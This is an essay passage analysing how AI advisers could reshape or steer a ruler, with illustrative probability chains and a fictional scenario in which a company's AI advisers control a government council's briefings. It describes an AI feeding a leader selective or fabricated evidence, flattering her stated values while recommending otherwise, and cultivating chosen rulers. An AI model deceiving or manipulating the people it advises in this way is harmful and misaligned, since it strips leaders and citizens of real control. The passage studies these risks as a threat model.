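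Other links lower the total probability. A strong lean in the advice changes a leader's values more but is easier to notice, and a leader who notices it may stop using the adviser. An excellent adviser may also be good at telling her what she has overlooked, including how she has changed. Even so, if the links are only moderate, as in the example, they matter less than the disagreement over how easily values move.

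An AI could also get a ruler with suitable values without changing anyone's. *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that it could back several ambitious people and then concentrate on those who make progress. It would choose someone who already had the right loyalties, so it would not need to replace an adult's, which the paper agrees is hard. The ruler would not be AI-reshaped in the sense used here, but the country might end up with much the same government as under a reshaped one.

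### Steering a ruler whose values stay the same

The chain leaves out a ruler who keeps her values and still does what the AI recommends, because she believes false things or has let it make decisions for her. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives a fictional example. In 2029 the American government sets up a council of officials and company executives to oversee AI. One company, Apex, holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and China overtaking the country, and the proposal is dropped. By 2035 Apex's systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and determine what the other members see.

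The officials in the scenario want prosperity and national security throughout, and they don't come to care about anything new. They vote for whatever, according to their briefings, will achieve those goals.

The same kind of illustrative chain can describe this route, again with 0.7 for reliance and 0.5 for a steady lean. Decisions are probably much easier to move than values, given how far people followed good advisers in laboratory experiments. It would be surprising if a steady lean changed none of her important decisions over ten years, so the chain uses 0.8 for the chance that it changes at least one. Errors of fact are also easier to correct than changes in values, because budgets miss their targets and opponents can point to the evidence, so it uses 0.25 for the chance that nothing corrects them.

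0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.07

That is 7 per cent, eight times the figure for changed values in the low column. If adults' values couldn't be changed at all, the chance of an AI-reshaped ruler would fall to zero, but this 7 per cent would stay the same.

An adviser on this route can even sound as if it shares her values. Participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* preferred an AI adviser that appealed to values they favoured but recommended a decision that didn't follow from them. A head of government who cares most about loyalty might prefer an adviser that always talks about loyalty, and pay less attention to what it recommends.

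### How much resistant values protect anyone

Values that resist change do protect a ruler in some ways. She can recover quickly from being steered. If someone shows her that the evidence against her old adviser was fake, she will want him back and will probably be furious with the AI. The AI also has to keep deceiving her, which it wouldn't need to do if her values had changed. Every new decision needs another selective briefing, and each one adds to the risk of exposure.

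A humane leader's values also limit what she can be steered into. Getting her to order something cruel would take elaborate false beliefs, such as that a minority was about to attack, while getting her to approve a merger is much easier. But rulers have believed such things about minorities before, and an AI adviser that supplied her with intelligence reports, news and statistics could make the story more consistent than any courtier could.

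Stable core values protect a ruler much more than they protect the people she governs, who live with her decisions whatever she values. If she starts a war because of a false report, or signs away powers that her successors can't recover, her later regret doesn't undo the decision. Evidence that adults' core values are stable is therefore reassuring about who she will be in ten years, but only slightly reassuring about what she will have done by then.

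Steering can also lead to reshaping. If a ruler dismisses her old friends because of false evidence, she loses the people most likely to notice if she changes. She may also come to terms with the dismissals by deciding that loyalty was never so important.

### Who is ruling?

If a ruler would reverse a decision after seeing the evidence her AI adviser left out and learning how it chose what to show her, the adviser steered her and the decision wasn't really hers. By this test, the company's executives are in charge in the Apex scenario, because they rule through the AI. It is harder to tell who is in charge when a ruler delegates decisions, because she may endorse the arrangement as a whole without knowing what the AI has decided in her name. Who is in charge then depends on how many of those decisions she would keep after reading them.

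A ruler whose values have changed passes this test easily. Even if she were shown everything, she would stand by every decision, because they all fit what she now cares about. We would instead have to ask what she would have valued without the adviser. *How to prevent "aligned" AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* points out that the longer people and AI systems live together, the harder it gets to tell what humanity would have valued without AI. It adds that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another.

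Influencing a ruler isn't enough to count as ruling. Yakovlev and Chernyaev influenced Gorbachev, but hardly anyone would say they ruled the Soviet Union. Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, and he expects AI systems to have better values on average than people do. If he is right about their values, some rulers reshaped by AI might govern better than they would have otherwise. It would still be unclear whether the ruler, or the voters who chose her, had any say in the change.

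A better criterion might be how much a leader's new values depend on which adviser she had. If different AI systems would have led her to very different values, while one system would have led very different leaders to the same values, then her values depend more on the AI than on her. Nobody can test this on a single leader, but researchers could look for signs of it across many. If officials in several countries used the same system for years and their priorities grew more alike, while those of colleagues who used another system or none did not, the AI would be the most likely explanation.
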